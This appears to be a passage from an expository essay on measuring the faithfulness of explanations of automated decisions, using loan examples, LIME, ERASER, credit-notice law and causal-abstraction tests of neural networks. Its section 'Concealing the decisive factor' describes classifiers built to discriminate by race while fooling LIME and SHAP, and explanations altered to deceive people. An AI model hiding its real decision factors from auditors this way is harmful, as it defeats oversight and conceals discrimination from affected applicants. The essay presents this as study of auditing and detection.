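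Bob can count errors over all cases, or give more weight to cases like Alice's. The table shows how much this choice matters for Ana. It measures simplicity roughly, by the number of entries, and treats Ana's own file and the three that differ from it in one entry as her nearest files.

| Who the lender refuses, according to Bob | Entries used | Errors in all 8 files | Errors in the 4 nearest files |
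|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| anyone with a recent default | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| anyone with high card use | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| anyone with a short history and high card use | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| anyone who meets the full rule | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Over all eight files, "recent default" is on the frontier and dominates "short history and high card use", the correct explanation of Ana's refusal, even though "recent default" is wrong about her. Over the nearest files, the correct explanation is on the frontier and dominates the full rule because it is simpler and just as accurate.

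Watson and Floridi include relevance because equally simple and accurate explanations can differ in how useful they are to the person who hears them. For example, a bank lends only to people who are white or wealthy, and it refuses Alice, who is black and poor. "Because you aren't wealthy" and "because you aren't white" are equally simple, and each gives the wrong decision for one of the four kinds of applicant. The bank gives the first explanation. If Alice sues, she gains 5 if the reason was race and loses 1 if it was wealth. She becomes 90 per cent confident in whichever explanation she hears. If she hears about wealth, suing has an expected value of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, so she does nothing. If she hears about race, the expected value is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4, so the explanation that mentions race is better for her.

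The example makes a good case against the bank, but Bob could instead say "Because you are neither white nor wealthy," which is hardly any longer and is right about everyone. Measuring relevance by what Alice believes is also a problem, because the explanation would still score 4.4 if she wrongly believed that the bank had considered race, and she would lose money by suing. The accuracy score might not reveal the mistake, because a surrogate that uses race can closely match the decisions of a model that doesn't.

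### One simplification, two questions

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM used a model of nitrogen pollution that assumed nitrogen from roads travels only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. The assumption saved computing time. Someone who wanted to know only how much nitrogen a road deposits on a neighbouring field might have used the model safely. But as Sullivan recounts, the model overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped.

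The points system has the same problem. Suppose the clerk stopped reading at Ben's default. He has 4 points and asks four questions.

| Ben's question | Answer from the points system | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Will I get the loan if I clear my default? | No, you will still have 2 points. | yes |
| What if I also use my cards less? | Yes, you will have 1 point. | yes |
| Did the clerk count my card use against me? | Yes, it added 1 point. | no |
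| Did my default count twice as much as my card use? | Yes, 2 points against 1. | no |

Ben can safely use the points system to work out what he should change, but not what the clerk did. If he thinks the lender had no right to see his card records, he will complain, wrongly, that the clerk used them to refuse him. The last answer isn't true of the lender's rule either, since the system would give the same decisions whether a default were worth 3 points or 50.

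An elaborate warning about idealisation probably wouldn't help Ben much. It would be better to tell him that the points show which changes would get him the loan, and that the clerk refused him because of his default. Sullivan makes a similar recommendation about *recourse*, or advice on how to get a different decision. Such advice may leave out the main reason for a decision if the applicant can't change it, but the explainer has to present it as advice, not as an explanation. "You would get the loan if you were wealthier" is true of Alice, and she may be able to act on it. If she asks why the bank refused her, the bank also has to tell her the part her race played.

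## Testing an explanation against the decider's behaviour

Ben can check some of the points system's answers without knowing how the clerk works. Someone could submit a copy of his file, changed to show no default and lower card use, and see what the lender does. Most explanations imply something about what the decider would do in altered cases, and researchers have based many fidelity scores on comparisons like this one.

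### Agreement overall and near one case

A surrogate makes decisions of its own, so the simplest measure of its fidelity is how often its decisions match the original's. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this measure to the assumption, which they find throughout the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A surrogate that decides a file differently from the lender can't be following the same steps, so disagreement counts against it as a description of the lender's reasoning. But the points system shows that two models can make the same decisions by reasoning differently, so even perfect agreement doesn't prove that the surrogate describes the lender's reasoning correctly.

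An explanation can also match most of the decider's decisions and still be wrong about the person who asked. The rule "refuse if and only if there is a recent default" predicts the decision correctly for seven of the eight files, but not for Ana's.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed measuring fidelity near a single case instead. LIME, which is their method, looks for the surrogate g that makes

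L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

as small as possible. Here f is the original model and Ω(g) is the surrogate's complexity, such as the number of features it uses. L is the surrogate's error on altered copies z of the actual case x:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D measures how far a copy is from the actual case, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A smaller σ gives distant copies less weight.

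LIME usually fits a weighted sum, but its objective allows other kinds of surrogate, so we can use the same weights to compare simple rules. Here D is the number of entries in which a file differs from the applicant's, and σ is 1. The applicant's own file has a weight of 1, a file that differs in one entry has 0.37, and one that differs in two has 0.02. The table shows how much of the total weight falls on files that the surrogate decides correctly.

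| Who the lender refuses, according to the surrogate | All 8 files, equal weights | Near Ana | Near Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone with a recent default | 88% | 54% | 83% |
| anyone with a short history and high card use | 63% | 98% | 65% |
| everyone | 63% | 65% | 98% |

The rule about defaults does best of the three overall but worst near Ana. Near Ben, "everyone" does best, because no single change to his file would get him the loan. That rule correctly describes how the lender treats files like his, but it doesn't mention anything in his file. A rule can therefore have very high fidelity near a case without explaining the decision.

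Narrowing the neighbourhood can make an explanation worse, even though a complicated model should look simpler close up. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) found that LIME's surrogate may degenerate as σ approaches zero. The loan rule has a similar problem. As σ shrinks, "the lender refuses everyone" comes closer to perfect agreement near Ana, because eventually only her own file counts.

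LIME can still reveal that a classifier decides for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online posts as being about atheism or Christianity. The classifier was right about 94 per cent of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

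They also admit that this kind of surrogate cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of the patches in a photograph will explain the label. If a model is complicated even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well. They suggest measuring how often the surrogate agrees with the model on the altered copies and reporting the result to the user, which would at least warn Ana if the surrogate was wrong about her own file.

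### Removing the cited facts

Many explanations only identify part of the input, such as a phrase in a review or an entry in a file, so they provide no decisions to compare with the model's. Researchers test these explanations by removing parts of the input. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines two scores for this. Let R be the set of cited facts and s the model's support for the decision it actually made, such as the probability it gives that decision.

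comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that support for the decision falls when the cited facts are removed. A *low* sufficiency score is also good, despite the name, because it means that the cited facts alone support the decision almost as well as the whole input does.

Let s be 1 if the lender refuses a loan and 0 if it makes one. We remove a fact by replacing its entry with 0.

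| Applicant | Facts cited | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | U | 1 | 1 |
| Ana | H and U | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | D | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | D and H | 1 | 0 |
| either | H, U and D | 1 | 0 |

Citing only card use for Ana gives the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency, because she would have got the loan with lower card use, but high card use alone is not enough for a refusal. Citing only the default for Ben gives the reverse scores, because his default is enough for a refusal, but the lender would still refuse him without it. The clerk's remark "It was your card use" could mean that the refusal depended on card use, which comprehensiveness tests, or that card use was enough for a refusal, which sufficiency tests.

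An explanation that cites the whole file scores perfectly on both measures for either applicant, so a fair comparison needs a limit on the explanation's length. For methods that rank words by importance, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results.

An explanation that cites both Ben's default and his short history also gets a perfect result. But if his clerk stopped reading at the default, she never considered his history. The accurate explanation then cites only the default, and it has the worst possible comprehensiveness.

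*ERASER* is a collection of seven sets of texts in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. On film reviews, the words that LIME ranked highest had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for words in random order. Rankings by *attention*, the weight that a network gives each word when it combines them, scored 0.13. Attention agreed better with the marked passages, scoring 0.42 against LIME's 0.28 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so by these measures the explanation that looked more like a person's reasons was a worse guide to the model. On a set of factual claims to verify, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random order. DeYoung and colleagues treat their scores as a starting point and call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

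Tests that remove parts of the input usually assume that each part contributes independently of the others, which is one reason for caution. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption without endorsing it. The loan rule violates it, because Ana's card use either determines the outcome or has no effect, depending on the length of her history.

### Predicting the size of a change

Some explanations give every feature a number. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test whether those numbers predict how the output changes. If φ is the list of scores and I is a change to the input, then

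infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The product φ · I is the predicted change in output, found by multiplying each score by the change in its feature and adding the results. The bracket contains the actual change. Low infidelity means that the explanation's predictions are close to the actual changes.

The best explanation depends on which changes we average over. Suppose we set only one of Ana's H and U to 0. Either change turns the refusal into a loan, so scores of 1 for H and 1 for U predict perfectly, while her Shapley shares of 1/2 and 1/2 have an infidelity of 1/4. Now suppose we always set both to 0. The decision still changes by only 1, so 1/2 and 1/2 predict perfectly, while 1 and 1 predict a change of 2 and have an infidelity of 1.

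If we change only one entry at a time, the lender refuses Ben every time. The explanation with the lowest infidelity then gives every entry a score of 0, which would lead him to conclude that nothing in his file mattered.

Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. Shapley values do so for one choice, and gradients approach the minimum for another as the changes become very small. A researcher comparing the two methods can favour either one by her choice of changes, perhaps without noticing. Yeh and colleagues also study *sensitivity*, which measures how much an explanation varies when the input changes slightly. An explanation that is identical for every case has the lowest sensitivity, so nobody should minimise sensitivity alone.

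### Inputs nobody would submit

Deleting the important words from a film review leaves a text that no reviewer would write. If the model then becomes less confident, it may have relied on those words, or it may respond erratically to broken text. Yeh and colleagues point out that removing scattered pixels from an image loses very little information, because the surrounding pixels show roughly what was there. They remove whole squares instead.

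The comprehensiveness score also depends on which value replaces the one removed. We removed Ana's high card use by writing 0, which means low card use. If we had written 1 instead, her file would have stayed the same, and citing her card use would have scored 0 rather than 1. There may be no neutral value that can stand for a missing entry.

These unnatural inputs are common in practice. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) plots records from a dataset about criminal defendants alongside the altered copies that LIME makes of them, and the two groups look very different. One response is to retrain the model on inputs with the features removed, as the ROAR benchmark does. The altered inputs then resemble the model's training data, but the researcher is studying a new model, which may have learned to rely on the remaining features. This is a serious drawback for someone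 who wants to know why the original model refused her.

### Concealing the decisive factor

The tests described so far assume that the decider has no stake in the result. Slack and colleagues showed how to build a classifier that decides real cases entirely by race or gender while LIME and SHAP give innocuous explanations of its decisions. Ordinary models may never behave like this, but a regulator still can't clear a lender of discrimination just because these methods don't list race among the important features.

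Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, discuss a bank employee who refuses a loan to someone she dislikes and blames a model's recommendation, much like the officer who disliked Ana's family. They separate two measures that such an employee could satisfy to different degrees. *Decision fidelity* is how well someone can work out the decision from the input and the explanation. *Explanation fidelity* is how closely the explanation matches a trusted one:

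explanation fidelity = 1 − ‖trusted − given‖ / ‖trusted‖

If the given explanation doubles every score in the trusted one, explanation fidelity falls to 0. But an observer who has learned from past cases to correct for the doubling can still predict every decision. Decision fidelity can also be perfect when an explanation omits a factor that influenced the decision, if the remaining factors clearly indicate the same result. Explanation fidelity would detect the omission, but it requires a trusted explanation, and an auditor who had one would have little need for the employee's.

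A more direct way to find an omitted factor is to compare two cases that differ only in that factor. Schneider and colleagues prove that nobody can hide a factor from an auditor who has two such cases that received different decisions. The auditor who sends the officer two clean files with different surnames uses this method. A clean file and a copy with a default added would likewise expose a lender that denied ever considering defaults. But such a pair doesn't show that a particular letter was wrong to omit the factor, because Ana's letter can be accurate without mentioning defaults.

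Real data may not contain a suitable pair of cases to compare, and some lies contain no inconsistency. Schneider and colleagues imagine a system that always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with explanations to match. Only someone with independent knowledge of cats and dogs could catch it. In their experiment with 200 people, altered explanations of text classifications fooled participants. A trained detector could identify such alterations with more than 80 per cent accuracy, given enough knowledge of the subject.

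*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests an explanation before anyone receives it. A language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision and splits it into separate claims. The system then edits the input and runs the other model again to check each claim. In the open-world game Crafter, 46 per cent of the predictions drawn from the resulting explanations were correct, compared with 20 per cent for the best existing method and 18 per cent when the language model reflected on its draft without running these tests.

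Their system counts a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the decision unchanged. This is the but-for test again, so it would reject "the lender refused Ben because of his default" even if the clerk looked only at the default.

Kim and colleagues also warn about familiar tasks, such as using a standard table of borrowers to predict who will default. A language model may guess another model's decisions from general knowledge of borrowers, regardless of the explanation. A high score then reflects how typical the decider is. To measure fidelity, a researcher needs cases in which the decider does something general knowledge wouldn't predict.

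### How the scores disagree

These scores can rank the same explanations in different orders. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega construct a model with four yes/no inputs. In the actual case all four are 1 and the output is 20. Setting one input to 0 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. The table compares three explanations, each of which scores all four inputs and cites the two with the highest scores.

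| Scores given to the inputs | Inputs cited | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one measure. Scores of 12, 3, 2 and 1 match the effects of changing one input at a time, so their infidelity is 0. But if only inputs 1 and 2 keep their values, the output is just 1, so those two inputs together support very little of the output. Changing an input from 0 to 1 never lowers this model's output, so the disagreement between the measures doesn't come from erratic behaviour in the model.

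Shanklin and colleagues then show that every score they examine results from three choices:

- *Comparisons*: which altered inputs to try.
- *Assessment*: which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- *Aggregation*: how to combine the results into one number.

They express eight published scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Four of them look like this.

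| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the cited facts | how far support falls | none needed |
| Sufficiency | the cited facts alone | how much support remains | none needed |
| Infidelity | changes drawn from a chosen distribution | how well the scores predict the change in output | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features, all of one size, replaced by baseline values | actual change, paired with the total score of the replaced features | correlation |

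Small differences in these choices can change how an explanation scores. Doubling all the scores in an explanation usually changes its infidelity but not its faithfulness correlation. Comprehensiveness counts only a fall in support, while another of the eight, the prediction gap on important features, counts a change in either direction. If removing a phrase made the model more confident, the phrase would score badly on comprehensiveness but well on the prediction gap.

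Requiring only that an explanation be faithful to the model leaves all of these choices open. A developer who reports that her explanations are "90 per cent faithful" has told us very little unless she also reports which inputs she altered, what she counted as success and how she combined the results.

### One requirement or rival concepts

The disagreement has discouraged some researchers. Shanklin and colleagues cite one study that judged some of these measures too unreliable for practical use, and another that doubted whether faithfulness was a sensible goal for some models that work on networks of connected data. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued, on grounds much like Rudin's, that perfect faithfulness is practically unattainable. They wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, perhaps separately for each task or region of the possible inputs. Measuring by region would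 suit a surrogate like the rule about defaults, but researchers would still have to choose what to measure within each region.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of the disagreement. People might have rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. They might share one requirement too vague to apply without more detail. Or they might agree on a precise quantity but measure it with different errors. Measurement error can't be the main problem, because each formula defines its own quantity, so the formulas would give different results even if everyone calculated them perfectly.

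They conclude that the scores specify one shared requirement in different ways. Each of the eight measures whether a claim about the model matches its outputs, but the claim differs from score to score. This is expected, because a highlighted phrase or a list of numbers isn't itself a claim. "High card use" could mean that the refusal depended on Ana's card use or that her card use was enough for a refusal. People can test different readings and still agree on what accuracy is.

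One could reply that Shanklin and colleagues built this agreement into their scheme by admitting only scores that depend on the model's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal steps would reject all eight. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a conflict between concepts, and they limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanations and scores they studied.

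Within that limit their view is convincing. The first claim about Ana's card use is true and the second is false, whichever of them "faithful" really refers to. The single requirement may even apply beyond the limit. People who judge explanations by a model's outputs and people who judge them by its internal steps can agree that an explanation is accurate if its claims are true, and disagree only about which claim the explainer made. But checking a claim about what Ben's clerk considered requires evidence about the steps inside the decider, which the eight scores don't provide.

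### Letters that refuse credit

American law requires explanations much like the lender's letter to Ana. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and its implementing Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant its "principal reasons". The regulation's official interpretation requires them to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The clerk who blamed Ana's low income would have broken this rule. A lender also can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose its own method for selecting reasons.

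The rule is still in force, although the guidance around it has changed. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty to give accurate reasons as other lenders. It withdrew that guidance in 2025. In 2026 it removed Regulation B's "effects test", which concerned practices that burden a protected group more than others, regardless of the lender's intent. Shanklin and colleagues report that the 2026 rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and that neither change affected the statute or the official interpretation quoted above.

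Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a way for lenders to choose their reasons. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the method. Choosing reasons is easy if a model just adds up separate effects, but it becomes difficult when factors interact. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Group related entries into factors that a letter can name, such as several measures of credit history.
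2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's among the factors, using Shapley values. The score is the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the applicant will default.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximising a fidelity score. For a letter N that names k factors, the score is

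correlation between s(x) − s(x with the factors in G replaced) and |N ∩ G| / k

where G is a randomly chosen group of factors, drawn with probabilities taken from Shapley's method, and replacing a factor means giving it its value in the reference profile. A letter scores well if the score for default tends to fall furthest when G contains many of the factors that the letter names. The bank's method therefore commits it to particular comparisons, a particular assessment and a particular way of combining them, and the lender needs a reason for each.

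The reference profile is one such choice. Nair and colleagues allow several, but their illustration uses a very favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer an approved applicant close to the passing score. The letter has to explain why the lender refused this applicant rather than approving her, and she needs to know where she fell short. The official interpretation also supports this choice, since one of its example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

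That advice narrows the choice of reference but doesn't always settle it. Two approved applicants each differ from Ana in one entry. One has a short history and low card use, and comparing Ana with her attributes the refusal entirely to Ana's card use. Comparing Ana with the other, her friend Carla, attributes it entirely to Ana's history. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes averaging over several references, which with equal weights would attribute half the refusal to Ana's history and half to her card use. But it points out that the shares can add up exactly even if the lender hasn't chosen suitable references. Grouping entries causes another problem, because a large share for "revolving credit" doesn't show whether the applicant's balance was too high or her limit too low.

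Interactions between factors are harder to handle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the letter has room for two reasons. A short credit history and high card use raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected | In the letter? |
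|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | no |
| High card use | 2 | 4 | no |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | yes |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | yes |

The letter names late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. The four effects together put her 9.5 above the reference. Suppose the lender refuses anyone more than 6 above it. If her high card use is a clerical error, correcting it would bring her down to 5.5 and get her the loan, but the letter gives her no reason to check her card records. Correcting either factor named in the letter would leave her above 6.

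The lender considered both stated factors, so the letter contains no false statement about them. Whether it is accurate as a list of *principal* reasons depends on what "principal" means. The letter is right if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of the difference, but it omits the two most important if they are the factors whose correction would have helped most. The official interpretation doesn't specify which meaning applies. Shanklin and colleagues think the aim of letting applicants find errors and improve their records counts against the Shapley ranking, but not decisively.

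Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails in some cases. Suppose the model adds 4 points if an applicant has a short history, high card use, or both. For an applicant with both, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter, even though together they account for 4 points. The Shapley ranking at least gives each of them 2 points. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule to replace it.

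A lender could handle both cases better by listing factors that interact as a single reason. In the original example, "short credit history combined with high card use" would come first, with 4 points, followed by late payments. The letter would be slightly longer, but the applicant would know to check her card records.

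## Testing an explanation against the process inside

Two more loan officers, A and B, have never heard of Ana's family. Both actually use the points system, in which a default counts double and 2 points are enough for a refusal. They add the points in different orders, and each writes a subtotal on a slip of paper before finishing.

- Officer A writes down P = H + U, then refuses if P + 2D ≥ 2.
- Officer B writes down Q = U + 2D, then refuses if Q + H ≥ 2.

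Both totals come to H + U + 2D, so the officers agree on all eight files, and no test that compares only files and decisions can tell them apart.

Suppose someone explains a refusal by saying that the officer first checked whether the applicant had both a short credit history and high card use, then looked for a default. This describes officer A, whose slip shows 2 when an applicant has both and a smaller number otherwise, but not officer B, who combines card use with the default before considering the history. To check the explanation, an auditor has to look at how the officer got from the file to the decision.

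### Swapping the slips

Reading the slips isn't quite enough, since an officer could write down a number and then ignore it. The auditor can find out what a slip does by exchanging it for another. Researchers who study neural networks call this an *interchange intervention*, or swap test. It works like this:

1. Write the explanation as a small causal model. Here C is 1 if H and U are both 1, and the officer refuses if C or D is 1.
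2. Say where the officer holds the intermediate value C. For A this is the slip with P on it. For B the only candidate is the slip with Q.
3. Choose two files, a *base* and a *source*.
4. Have the officer process the source file, and keep his slip.
5. Have him process the base file, but replace his slip with the one from the source before he finishes.
6. Make the same swap in the explanation, by taking C from the source file and D from the base file.
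7. Compare the two decisions.

The base is a clean file, with H, U and D all 0, and the source is Ana's file, with H = 1, U = 1 and D = 0.

| | Value from Ana's file | Last step, on the clean file | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | C = 1 | C or D is 1 | refuse |
| Officer A | P = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | refuse |
| Officer B | Q = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | grant |

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the decisions match. Eight files make 64 pairs, and A matches the explanation in all of them, while B matches it in 36. Eight of those 36 pairs use the same file as both base and source, so the swap changes nothing. B matches in 28 of the other 56 pairs, or half.

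Under a different explanation, which matches B in all 64 pairs, he grades the card use and the default together as clear (Q = 0), borderline (Q = 1) or fatal (Q = 2 or 3), and the history matters only in borderline cases.

The test shows which entries an officer combined but not when he combined them. A would also pass if he looked up the default first and still kept the history and card use on a separate slip, so "first" and "then" in the explanation need other evidence. The test also has a problem if Ben's clerk stopped at the default. Four of the eight files show a default, and for those she would never have worked out anything about history and card use, so there would be no value to carry over.

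### Intervening and simplifying in either order

The swap test checks one consequence of a more general condition. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two structural causal models, one more detailed than the other, can both describe the same system. Let τ be a map that turns each detailed state into a simple one, and ω a map that turns each intervention on the detailed model into one on the simple model. The simple model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

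τ(result of the detailed model under i) = result of the simple model under ω(i)

In other words, intervening and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening. Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to cover every intervention allowed on the simple model, so that each corresponds to a possible intervention on the system itself. When the models involve chance, the two sides of the equation are probability distributions.

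For officer A, τ leaves the entries and the decision unchanged and turns P into C, with 2 becoming 1 and both 0 and 1 becoming 0. If the auditor writes 1 on the slip for a file without a default, A grants the loan, and the simplified state is C = 0 and a loan. She gets the same result if she simplifies first and sets C to 0 in the explanation, because A treats subtotals of 0 and 1 the same way. For B, no rule could turn Q into C. His slip shows 1 both for Ana and for an applicant with high card use, a longer history and no default, but C is 1 for Ana and 0 for the other applicant.

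Some simplifications can't work for anybody because they combine causes that have different effects. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some trials found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found that raising it had the opposite effect. The total combines LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet that raises either one raises the total, so "raise total cholesterol" doesn't describe an intervention with a single effect. "The number of marks against the applicant" is a bad variable for the same reason. An applicant with one mark is refused if the mark is a default but gets the loan if it is high card use.

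Whether an explanation fits depends heavily on which interventions the definition allows. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) recounts a 2019 objection by Beckers and Halpern that probabilities and the choice of allowed interventions can hide important differences between models. For example, if the auditor may change only the entries in the file, the explanation also fits officer B, because τ can compute C directly from H and U without using his slip.

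Beckers and Halpern therefore proposed stricter definitions, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) restates. An abstraction is *strong* if it holds for every intervention on the simple model. It is *constructive* if each simple variable also gets its value from its own group of detailed variables, and the groups don't overlap. For the abstraction to be constructive, C needs its own group of variables in the officer's procedure, which P provides but Q doesn't.

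In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) extend the theory and use it to compare methods for explaining neural networks. They show that every constructive abstraction combines three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. A's explanation only merges values, since it no longer distinguishes 0 from 1. The paper also treats behavioural tests such as LIME's as a special case in which the simple model has only an input and an output. Such a model has no intermediate value to swap, so those tests can't tell A from B.

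### Finding the slip in a neural network

A neural network is made of a series of layers. Each layer computes many numbers, called *activations*, one for each of its neurons, from the layer before. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network and can set any activation exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But they lack a description that a person can follow. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that looks for one inside the network.

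Testing an explanation against a network's internal process is difficult because the network doesn't label its internal values, and a single neuron rarely holds the value that an explanation mentions. In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, two hidden numbers hold a pair of yes/no inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Neither number is one of the inputs, but reversing the rotation recovers both.

*Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger developed with other colleagues, looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm and decides how many numbers will stand for its intermediate value. A computer applies a reversible map φ to the layer's activations for the base and the source, swaps the chosen numbers, undoes φ and lets the network finish. It adjusts φ so that the network's answers after these swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.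 The researcher then measures the agreement on pairs that the search didn't use.

Sutter and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments, in which a network receives four short lists of numbers and must determine whether "are the first two lists equal?" and "are the last two equal?" have the same answer. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons until it was right more than 99 per cent of the time, and compared it with three algorithms. The first checks whether each pair of lists is equal, then compares the results. The second starts by checking only the first pair, and the third copies the first list and does everything else in one step.

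When the maps were rotations, the two algorithms that use equalities matched well in the early layers and much less well in the third. This could mean that the network works out the equalities early and has already used them by the third layer. The algorithm that copies the first list stayed near 50 per cent, no better than guessing. So far, the test supports some algorithms in some places and rejects others, as one would hope.

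### Which swaps, and how many?

An accuracy score depends on which swaps the auditor makes. Suppose the auditor takes every source slip from Ben's file. His Q of 3 leads to a refusal whatever the base file contains, and so does his C of 1 in the explanation. Officer B then matches the wrong explanation in all eight swaps.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, measured this effect on a network that recognises handwritten digits with more than 98 per cent accuracy. Each simple model was a smaller network with 256 neurons in a layer where the original had 512. Asiaee made some by merging neurons and others by removing half of them. In each trial, Asiaee took two images, swapped each of the 256 values with a fixed probability, made the corresponding swap in the original network and compared the digits the two networks gave.

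| How the smaller network was made | Accuracy, each value swapped with probability 0.1 | Accuracy, probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| merging neurons | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| dropping the neurons that varied least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| dropping neurons at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A researcher who reported only the milder swaps could call any of these simplifications faithful, including the one that dropped half the neurons at random. Under the heavier swaps, none of them is close to faithful. Neither column is the true score, and Asiaee recommends reporting results at several strengths of intervention.

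The number of swaps matters too. With n random swaps, fixed in advance, the measured accuracy is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A researcher needs 738 swaps to be 95 per cent sure that her estimate of the accuracy is within 5 percentage points of the true value. This guarantee fails if she keeps checking the result and stops when she likes it, as people often do. Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, ranges that remain valid however often she checks. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who bets against each possible value of the accuracy, at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. The researcher rejects a value if the gambler would have made a lot of money betting against it. When the results vary little, this method needs far fewer swaps than a cruder one. It took 342 swaps instead of 9,849 to establish that the merged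 network's accuracy under mild swaps was at least 0.95.

Asiaee states that these guarantees apply to the estimate, not the explanation. They can establish that a network matches an algorithm in at least 95 per cent of swaps of a stated kind, but not that the network uses that algorithm.

### Testing the parts left out

An explanation can get a perfect score in the swap test and still be wrong. An officer might work exactly like A but also refuse anyone with Ana's surname. If none of the auditor's files has that surname, his decisions match the explanation in all 64 pairs. The explanation leaves out the surname, which implies that it makes no difference, but the swaps never test this.

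Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built a measure that does test it. Their *causal abstraction error* is the average of

d(result of the explanation under ν, τ(result of the process under μ))

over randomly chosen interventions. Here ν is an intervention on the explanation, μ is a matching one on the process, and d measures how far apart the two results are. The measure differs from a swap test in three ways. It can check intermediate values as well as the final decision. It also tries various detailed states that correspond to the same simple one, so that for C = 0 the auditor would sometimes write 0 on A's slip and sometimes 1. And some of the interventions disturb parts of the process that the explanation omits. For the officer who dislikes the surname, this would mean replacing surnames at random and seeing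 whether any decisions changed.

Checking whether a measure can identify bad explanations requires explanations already known to be good or bad. Méloux and colleagues assembled ten well-understood systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network and the MOS 6502 microprocessor. They paired each system with its accepted explanation and with broken versions of it, then compared more than thirty measures. Measures based on matching outputs, statistical similarity or the information in internal states were unreliable. Only measures based on interventions separated the good explanations from the bad, and they did so reliably only when they also tested the parts of the system that the explanation left out.

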